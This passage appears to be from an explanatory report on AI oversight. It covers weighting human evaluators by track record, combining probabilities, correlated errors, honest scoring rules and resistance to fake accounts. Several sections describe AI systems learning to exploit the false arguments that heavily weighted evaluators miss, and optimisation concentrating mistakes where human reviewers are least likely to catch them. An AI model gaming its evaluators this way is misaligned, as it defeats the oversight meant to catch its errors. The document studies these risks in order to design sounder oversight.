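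Individual weights were also unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, only eight experts received weight in any split of the questions. Seven of those eight had all the weight in some splits and none in others, depending on which questions the analyst left out.

To test whether the differences in experts' scores were just noise, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, a thousand times per study. If the differences were noise, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffles, when chance would produce only two or three such studies. This is strong evidence that some experts were consistently better across the questions they answered. But experts usually answer the calibration questions in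 one sitting, and someone who was tired throughout would also look consistently worse, so the test can't show who will be better next year.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe rejected unequal weights, arguing that they are unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is so hard to build a valid measure of expertise. Cooke (2015) answered in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe (2015) replied in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments could settle the matter.

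Hemming and colleagues take a position in between, after applying the model to 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They conclude that performance weights can improve a panel's judgements, but that nobody can guarantee this in advance. They think calibration questions are mainly useful for showing which way of combining the answers works best, even if that is equal weights. This seems the most useful lesson for AI oversight, where an organisation could compare both methods on claims it has already checked. It would have to adapt the scores, since evaluators usually judge whether a claim is true and don't give percentiles.

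### Averaging probabilities

When evaluators state probabilities, an organisation can average them instead of counting votes, giving more weight to better evaluators. The result depends on the type of average used. Colson and Cooke point out that 0.01 and 0.99 have an ordinary average of 0.5, a geometric average of about 0.10 and a harmonic average of about 0.02. Averaging the ends of intervals can be worse. If one expert is 90 percent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another is 90 percent sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged interval is 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely.

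An ordinary average can also be too cautious. Suppose three evaluators each think a claim is 80 percent likely to be true, so their average is 80 percent. If one checked the calculation, another the source and the third the wording, someone with all their evidence would be more confident than any of them. Starting from even odds, three independent pieces of evidence that each favour the claim by 4 to 1 together favour it by 64 to 1, or about 98 percent. If all three evaluators relied on the same source, the combined estimate should stay at 80 percent.

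The truth usually lies somewhere between these cases, so it can help to push the average towards 0 or 1. One way is to multiply the average log-odds by a factor:

ln[p* / (1 − p*)] = a × average of ln[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is each evaluator's probability and p* is the adjusted one. When a is 1, the formula makes no adjustment, and when a is the number of evaluators, it treats all their evidence as independent. If a is 2, three judgements of 80 percent become 94 percent.

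The right factor depends on how much evidence the evaluators share and how well calibrated they are, so an organisation must estimate it from checked claims. The adjustment improves the expected Brier score from 0.15 to 0.11 if claims like this one prove true 94 percent of the time, but worsens it from 0.32 to 0.36 if they prove true only 80 percent of the time. The NYU debate judges were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90 percent sure, so making such judgements more extreme would probably do harm.

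### Evaluators who make the same mistakes

Everything so far assumes that evaluators err independently, which secret voting doesn't ensure. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article lists several causes that can affect everyone's vote, including shared evidence, shared ways of thinking, and distractions such as heat or noise. In AI oversight, one such cause is that the evaluators have all read the same AI system's argument.

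In the earlier panel of one evaluator at 80 percent and two at 70, the pair should outvote the first evaluator if their errors are independent. If the two always give the same verdict, the second vote adds no information. Their combined weight should then be 0.85, not 1.69, and the organisation should follow the first evaluator. Treating the pair as independent makes the panel right 70 percent of the time instead of 80. An organisation could make this mistake even with a perfectly accurate record for each evaluator, because the records don't show how the evaluators' errors overlap.

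Shared errors limit both the useful size of a panel and the value of selecting better evaluators. Suppose each evaluator is right on 75 percent of claims overall, but all of them misjudge the same 10 percent and err independently on the rest.

| Panel, deciding by majority | All errors independent | 10% of claims fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 evaluator | 75% | 75% |
| 5 evaluators | 90% | 87% |
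| 21 evaluators | 99% | 90% |
| An unlimited number | 100% | 90% |

If evaluators make errors independently, replacing five average evaluators with five who are right 82 percent of the time would raise accuracy from 90 to 96 percent. If every evaluator in both groups gets the same 10 percent of claims wrong, the replacement would raise accuracy only from 87 to 89 percent.

No set of weights can raise accuracy above 90 percent here, because every vote is wrong on the remaining 10 percent of claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a general version of this limit. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the members' shared circumstances point most people towards the truth, plus half the probability that those circumstances point neither way.

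Weighting can help when most but not all evaluators share a mistake. If checked claims show that one person catches misused citations and the rest don't, the organisation can give that person's verdict more weight on claims with citations. A single overall accuracy score would hide this difference. If all the evaluators share the mistake, the organisation can try to make their errors less similar by giving them different sources to check or recruiting people with different training.

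Discussion can spread a correct argument that only one person had noticed, but afterwards the group's judgements rest on the same information and are more alike. In the procedure that Hemming and colleagues used, each person has time to investigate and makes a private estimate, the group discusses the reasons, and each person then makes a second private estimate. An organisation that keeps both sets of estimates can see whether discussion corrected mistakes or spread them.

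### When an AI system looks for the mistakes

Shared errors are especially dangerous if training rewards an AI system for finding them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents did much of the research on making AI systems safe, optimisation would concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents' outputs might also be more closely related than those of human researchers, because the agents share training data and even internal parameters.

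An organisation might draw far too confident a conclusion from individually sound results if it combines them as though they were independent. Suppose the odds that a system is safe start out even, and five studies each favour that view by 4 to 1. The system is 99.9 percent likely to be safe if the studies are independent, but only 80 percent likely if they all rest on one assumption and add nothing to each other. The forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate and similar methods may fail because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

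*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from AISI, looks for a form of debate that could tolerate some systematic mistakes by people. Its model of debate breaks a large question into smaller ones and asks people some of them. Asking enough people solves the problem of random errors, but it doesn't help when people are systematically wrong about a question. The procedure then has to reach its conclusion through different questions.

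The post's proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may replace human answers of his choice with whatever he likes, on up to a share ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size, so an argument that depends entirely on one human verdict would fail.

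The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. Suppose people are right on 99 percent of the questions they normally receive. Skilled debaters may steer towards strange, rare questions, and most of these could fall within the 1 percent that people get wrong. An evaluator with an excellent record on ordinary claims might then be wrong on nearly every question that decides a debate. To check for this, an organisation would have to score its evaluators on questions from debates between trained systems.

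In the discussion below the post, a reader asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. One suggestion was to give some questions to larger, more expert teams with more time and compare their answers with the usual ones. Another was to raise ε until the method stops being useful, then lower it slightly. This second approach sets ε by how much error the method can tolerate rather than by how often people are actually wrong.

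The same reader raised a more fundamental problem. If Bob sees the main question before choosing which answers to replace, he may be able to replace every answer relevant to it, because only a tiny share of all possible questions would be relevant. Alice could then lose even when she is right.

### Combining human and AI raters

AI systems can also serve as evaluators, and their mistakes may differ from people's. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain and Bridgers (2024) present a goal for oversight in which people and AI together judge better than either could alone. One way to pursue this goal is to have an AI rater decide the claims it is sure about and pass the rest to people.

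Suppose the AI rater is confident about 70 percent of claims and right on 95 percent of those, but right on only 60 percent of the others. On its own it would be right 84.5 percent of the time. If people are right on 80 percent of the claims it passes on, the combination is right

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 90.5 percent

of the time. But people may also struggle with the claims that the AI finds hard. If their accuracy on these is 65 percent, the combination reaches only 86 percent, and if it is 55 percent, the AI would do better alone. The people's average accuracy on all claims doesn't settle the matter. An organisation should therefore choose human evaluators by their record on the claims the AI rater is unsure about.

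Dividing the work this way also leaves the AI rater's confident mistakes unchecked. In the example, these affect 3.5 percent of all claims. They are probably more common when the rater resembles the system it is checking, since both may accept the same false argument. Sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts would show how often the rater is confidently wrong, and which evaluators are willing to overrule it when it is.

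Another option is to give people an AI assistant for every decision, which Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, calls "rater assist". This could make each evaluator more accurate but also make their errors more alike. If three evaluators accept the same false statement from the same assistant, their three votes provide no more evidence than one.

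## How can selection and weighting by record be gamed?

Once evaluators get work, pay or influence based on their track records, they have a reason to improve those records without improving their judgement. Training can also teach an AI system to appeal to the evaluators with the most influence, and the organisation that keeps the records can shape them to serve its own interests.

### When only the top scorer wins

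Under a proper scoring rule, people maximize their expected score by reporting honestly, but someone who needs to finish first can often improve their chances by exaggerating. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that applies equally to evaluators. Lena thinks a claim is 80 percent likely to be true, and her only rival has said 90 percent. If she reports 80 percent, she outscores the rival only if the claim is false, which she thinks has a 20 percent chance. If she reports 95 percent, she wins whenever the claim is true.

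When three forecasters compete, the most accurate one may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a 50 percent chance of happening. Alice forecasts 50 percent, Bob 90 percent and Charlie 10 percent. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by reporting a probability other than the correct one.

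Plain true-or-false verdicts create a similar temptation. If an evaluator is one point behind with one claim left and expects the leader to call it true, they can catch up only by calling it false, even if they believe it is true.

Longer contests don't remove the problem. In 2017 the data science platform Kaggle ran a contest to predict college basketball results, with 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes/no events. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, said afterwards that he had modelled what his competitors would submit and searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

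Witkowski and colleagues prove that no fixed formula for picking a winner can always make honesty the single best policy. They propose a lottery instead. After one claim, each of n competitors wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 − (p − o)², or one minus the squared error. Competitors cannot change each other's scores, so the only way to improve their chances is to raise their own expected score, which requires honesty. The table shows Lena's chances as she sees them.

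| Lena's report | If the top scorer wins | Under the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 46.0% |
| 80% | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 80% | 48.5% |

The lottery only slightly favours the better competitor. For a series of claims, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per claim and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. This will almost certainly find the best competitor if there are enough claims, but it can take a very large number. Suppose one of 50 evaluators is always certain and right, while the other 49 are always certain and wrong. The perfect evaluator has only a 4 percent chance of winning each lottery, and would finish first after 100 claims about one time in five.

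Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of claims this method needs grows roughly in proportion to n log n, compared with log n if everyone were honest. They found a second method that needs only about log n claims, because it makes the chance of winning change gradually with the total score. Under the second method, large exaggerations never improve anyone's chance of winning, but small ones still might.

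An organisation that keeps its best five evaluators faces the same problem, since anyone just below the cutoff has a reason to gamble. The NYU debate study limited this incentive by paying judges by the hour. An employer who uses scores to decide whom to keep can't fully remove it, because keeping the job is itself a reward for a high score.

### Improving a record without judging better

Evaluators who choose which claims to judge can avoid the hard ones. Someone who is right on 90 percent of easy claims and 60 percent of hard ones would average 75 percent on an even mix, but can score 90 percent by judging only easy ones. Incomplete records are common when participation is voluntary. In the news site FiveThirtyEight's 2018–19 contest to forecast American football games, only 302 of 15,702 participants made a forecast for every game, according to data used in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible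 Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020). Adjusting scores for difficulty helps, but evaluators may still be better than the statistical model at predicting which claims they will judge correctly.

Evaluators can earn an excellent record by copying others. If five independent evaluators are each right 75 percent of the time, their majority verdict is right 90 percent of the time. A sixth person who sees their verdicts and copies the majority will also score 90 percent. The standard formula for weights would then give the copier twice the weight of any of the five, even though the copied vote adds no information. An organisation can prevent this by hiding verdicts until everyone has answered, although evaluators could still copy from the same AI assistant.

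Gold questions stop working when evaluators recognise them, which becomes more likely if colleagues share the answers and the organisation reuses the questions. An evaluator who recognises 80 percent of the gold questions and guesses on everything else will score about 90 percent on the gold questions and about 50 percent on the real work.

A bad record is of little use if the evaluator can abandon it. Shrinkage pulls short records towards the average, so anyone rated below average gains by opening a new account. A person can also open many accounts and keep only the one that happens to score best. If someone guesses on 20 true-or-false claims from each of 50 accounts, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one account will score 75 percent or more.

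Giving newcomers the lowest possible standing removes the incentive for evaluators with bad records to rejoin under new identities. But *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites earlier work showing that distrusting newcomers is inefficient. An organisation that does this makes little use of honest recruits' early work.

Finally, someone can build a good record and then misuse it. An evaluator who has judged 285 of 300 claims correctly scores 95 percent, and would still score 89 percent after 20 deliberately wrong verdicts. If the organisation counted only the latest 100 claims, the score would fall to about 76 percent, but scores based on fewer claims depend more on luck.

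### Weights that change after every claim

Online weighting adjusts each evaluator's influence as answers become known. Everyone starts with the same weight, and after each scored claim the organisation multiplies it:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × loss)

The loss measures how wrong the evaluator was, from 0 to 1, and η sets how quickly the weights react. The method is useful because nobody has to know in advance which evaluator is best. If the organisation picks an evaluator's answer at random, with probability proportional to the evaluator's weight, its expected total loss is at most (1 + η) times the best evaluator's total loss, plus ln(n)/η for n evaluators. With 50 evaluators and η at 0.1, the limit is 1.1 times the best evaluator's total loss, plus about 39.

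This guarantee covers what evaluators report, which may differ from what they believe. In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017), Roughgarden and Schrijvers show what happens when the loss is the absolute error, |p − o|. An evaluator who believes a claim at probability b and reports p has an expected loss of

b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + p(1 − 2b)

Someone who thinks a claim is less than 50 percent likely to be true minimises their expected loss by reporting 0, even if they think it is 49 percent likely. If a colleague is certain that the claim is true, the average of the two people's beliefs is 74.5 percent, but the organisation receives reports of 0 and 100, which average 50 percent.

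Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that evaluators who want a high weight will be honest exactly when the multiplier applied to their weight is itself a strictly proper scoring rule. Squared error, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is the outcome, meets this condition. An organisation that cares about absolute error can also use an honest rule, but the guarantee is weaker. A simple weighted vote has a long-run loss of at most about twice that of the best evaluator if evaluators are honest regardless of the rule, while the best comparable rule Roughgarden and Schrijvers found for selfish evaluators guarantees only about 3.4 times.

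Freeman and colleagues argue that evaluators care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everyone's weight changes nobody's influence. Scoring by squared error then no longer guarantees honesty. Suppose 50 evaluators have equal weights, and 49 say a claim is certainly false while the last thinks it is 50 percent likely to be true. With η at 0.5, the last evaluator maximizes their expected share by reporting about 66 percent. If the claim is true, the other 49 lose half their weight, so the weight the dissenter keeps makes up a larger share of the total. With only two other evaluators, the best report is about 53 percent.

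Freeman and colleagues restore honesty by updating the shares directly:

new share = old share × [1 − η × (own loss − average loss)]

The average weights each evaluator's loss by their share, so the new shares still add up to 1. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) explains the general principle that evaluators do best by reporting honestly when their new share is a linear function of their own loss.

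Over T claims and K evaluators, the total loss under this rule exceeds the best evaluator's by at most 2√(T ln K), or about 0.04 per claim with 50 evaluators and 10,000 claims. But all 50 have to judge every claim, and the organisation has to learn every answer. Freeman and colleagues also give a version for when only one evaluator judges each claim. For the same numbers, its bound is larger than the worst possible loss and therefore uninformative, although the version did much better than that in their tests.

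The proof of honesty also assumes that evaluators think only about their share on the next claim. Evaluators who plan further ahead can gain by misreporting, though only by a negligible amount in the researchers' examples. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) presents the first rule that makes honesty strictly best for these evaluators while its average loss still approaches that of the best evaluator. The rule learns more slowly with a large group, because its excess loss grows with the square root of the number of evaluators (about 7 for 50 evaluators) instead of the square root of that number's logarithm (about 2).

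On the football forecasts, Freeman and colleagues' rule was almost exactly as accurate as a standard rule that doesn't guarantee honesty. But people had made those forecasts for a public leaderboard, before anyone applied either rule. The test therefore shows that a rule that guarantees honesty can be about as accurate as one that doesn't, but it didn't measure whether people exaggerate less when an organisation uses such a rule.

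### Weighting the people who train AI

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply online weighting to the human feedback that trains language models. In each period, such as a week, labelers see pairs of responses and state the probability that the first response in each pair is better. The system trains the model on the weighted average of their answers. Customers then use the model, and their experience shows which response was really preferred. The system then multiplies each labeler's weight by one minus a constant times their average squared error.

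With five labelers and 100 weeks, the recommended constant is about 0.12. A labeler with an average squared error of 0.1 would finish with about 12 times the weight of one with an error of 0.3.

Hao and Duan prove that labelers who want the largest total weight over time should report honestly, and that the system's average loss approaches that of the best labeler. Neither equal weighting nor using the median answer guarantees this. With the median, labelers who want their answer chosen would converge on a single answer that may match nobody's real opinion.

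The proof of honesty assumes that labelers value their raw weight, but their influence on the average depends on their share of the total weight. Freeman and colleagues' example shows that this difference can make exaggeration worthwhile. The proof also assumes that labelers expect customers to share their own preferences. A labeler who knows their taste is unusual would do better to predict the customers' taste.

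The method treats customer preferences as the ground truth, so if customers like a confident falsehood, it will give more weight to labelers who predict they will. It has been tested only in simulations with randomly generated labelers and answers, and not yet with real people trying to game it.

Honest reports can be much harder to secure when there is no ground truth. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who want the finished model to suit their own preferences. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting. The paper shows that a single strategic labeler can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad, for example by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

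They also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method gives k labelers at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and either can turn out very badly for the group. They propose a method that combines a median with cautious estimates of what people want. Under additional assumptions, labelers gain almost nothing by misreporting to it.

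This result does not rule out honest scoring of factual claims, because the organisation can compare a report with a checked answer. When labelers disagree about values, the organisation could charge them instead. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, design costs that make truthful reporting the best choice, but an organisation would need a practical way to impose them.

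### Fake accounts

One person with six accounts can outvote five honest evaluators. The damage is worse if the organisation scores people by agreement, since the six accounts will always agree with one another. Prost cites a well-known result that an open network cannot reliably prevent fake identities unless a central authority vouches for people. An employer that checks identity documents is much better protected than a volunteer programme such as Community Notes.

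A reputation system can still limit what each fake account achieves. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to interact with each other, or with resources such as films, and then learn how well each interaction went. In AI oversight, an interaction could be relying on an evaluator's verdict.

Any group of honest users who follow the protocol is guaranteed to do nearly as well as if they had known from the start whom to exclude. Each dishonest user can cause only limited damage, however large the community is and however cleverly the dishonest users coordinate. The limit rises more slowly than the number of interactions. If everyone interacts eight times as often, it quadruples. Some damage is unavoidable, because honest users have to interact with dishonest ones to find out who they are.

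The protocol assumes verifiable identities, so it does not stop someone from creating fake accounts, and a thousand of them could do up to a thousand times the damage of one. Christiano also notes that the protocol is not incentive-compatible for honest users, who might gain by departing from it. The guarantee rests on a mathematical proof, not on a test with real raters.

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami's Influence Limiter gives raters more influence as they prove informative. According to *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems* (2008), this caps the net damage an attacker can do at a fixed amount, whatever sequence of ratings they give. But it also discards some of what genuine raters know. According to IGERT, a US graduate research training programme, any recommender that withstands n fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log n units of information from each genuine rater.

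Prost proposes measuring several things about each account and using the lowest result, so that inflating one measure doesn't help. In simulations with made-up data, this lowered the rank of networks of fake accounts and of groups whose members praised each other. But it also made honest accounts' ranks match their quality less closely, because one poor result was enough to hold an account back.

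### AI systems fitted to a few evaluators

Weighting evaluators changes how much training rewards an AI system for exploiting each evaluator's mistakes. Suppose there are 21 evaluators, and each is always convinced by one kind of false argument that convinces nobody else. If all verdicts count equally towards the reward, each such argument gains about 5 percent of the possible approval. If one evaluator has 30 percent of the weight, the argument that fools them gains 30 percent. An evaluator with more than half the weight can approve a false claim alone.

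Training reinforces whatever earns approval, so a system will tend to learn the flawed arguments that the most heavily weighted evaluators miss. An evaluator's record won't reveal this weakness if the scored claims rarely contained such arguments. Selection can have the same effect. Five people chosen for their skill at finding faulty calculations may all overlook misused citations, and a system trained on their verdicts could learn to misuse citations more often.

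No experiment seems to have measured how much this happens when developers weight evaluators by record. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, which suggests the concern is realistic, but they did not compare equal and unequal weights. Influence can also become concentrated without any weighting policy if a few people supply most of the verdicts, as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did.

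### The organisation that keeps the records

An organisation that writes the answer key can favour evaluators who share its views. Suppose 20 of 100 gold questions are contested, and the organisation marks its own preferred answers as correct. Two evaluators are each right on 80 percent of the other questions, but one always agrees with the organisation on the contested ones and the other never does. They score 84 and 64 percent. A cutoff at 75 percent removes the dissenter, even though both did equally well on the uncontested questions.

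The choice of scoring rule can change the ranking even when the answer key is perfect. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of an event with a 70 percent chance of happening, for which one forecaster says 90 percent and another says 51 percent. The forecaster who says 51 percent has the better expected score under the squared-error rule, but the one who says 90 percent has the better expected score under the spherical rule, which is also proper. An organisation that tries several rules after seeing the results can therefore pick the one that favours the evaluators it prefers.

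A developer that wants its system approved could also fill the test with true claims, so that people who approve everything score well. Fixing the scoring rule in advance and having outsiders write or audit the answer key would make these kinds of gaming harder. But the outsiders would need access to confidential material and may have biases of their own.

### What the defences cost

Hidden, rotating gold questions make it harder to memorise answers. Giving each of 50 evaluators a separate set of 100 questions would require 5,000 checked answers. Giving everyone the same 100 questions, replaced every three months, would require only 400 a year, if everyone took each set at about the same time. The airport study that recommended replacing easy images did not test whether rotation prevents gaming.

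Capping weights limits the harm from a false record. The panel described earlier has one evaluator with a record of 90 percent and two at 70 percent. Without a cap, the panel follows the first evaluator and is right 90 percent of the time. A cap that lets the other two outvote the first lowers this to about 87 percent. But if the first evaluator gamed the record and is really guessing, the cap raises the panel's accuracy from 50 to 70 percent. In this example, the cap improves accuracy on average if the chance of such a false record is above about 14 percent. The Influence Limiter gives a proof for a related kind of limit but no evidence from AI oversight.

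Random assignment stops evaluators from choosing easy claims and makes it harder for anyone to steer a claim towards a sympathetic judge. But it also prevents the organisation from sending claims to specialists. If specialists are right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 70 percent in another, random assignment across the two fields lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 percent. Assigning a random tenth of the claims and scoring people only on those would reduce the loss to about one percentage point, but the records would grow ten times more slowly. Researchers routinely use random assignment to make fair comparisons, but apparently they haven't tested whether it stops evaluators from gaming their records.

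Held-out evaluators, whose verdicts never enter training, can show whether a system has learned to please particular people. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran a version of this test for InstructGPT. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training group 72 percent of the time and those of labelers outside it 70 percent of the time. The small gap suggests that the models fit little to individual labelers. But the test measured preferences, not whether anyone accepted false claims, and OpenAI did not weight the labelers by their records.

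To check whether evaluators are accepting falsehoods, an organisation could compare how often the two groups approve claims it knows to be false. If the true approval rates were 30 and 25 percent, each group would have to give about 640 verdicts on false claims for the difference to reach two standard errors. The held-out group also loses its independence if developers repeatedly use its verdicts to choose between versions of the system, so the organisation would have to replace the group's members from time to time.
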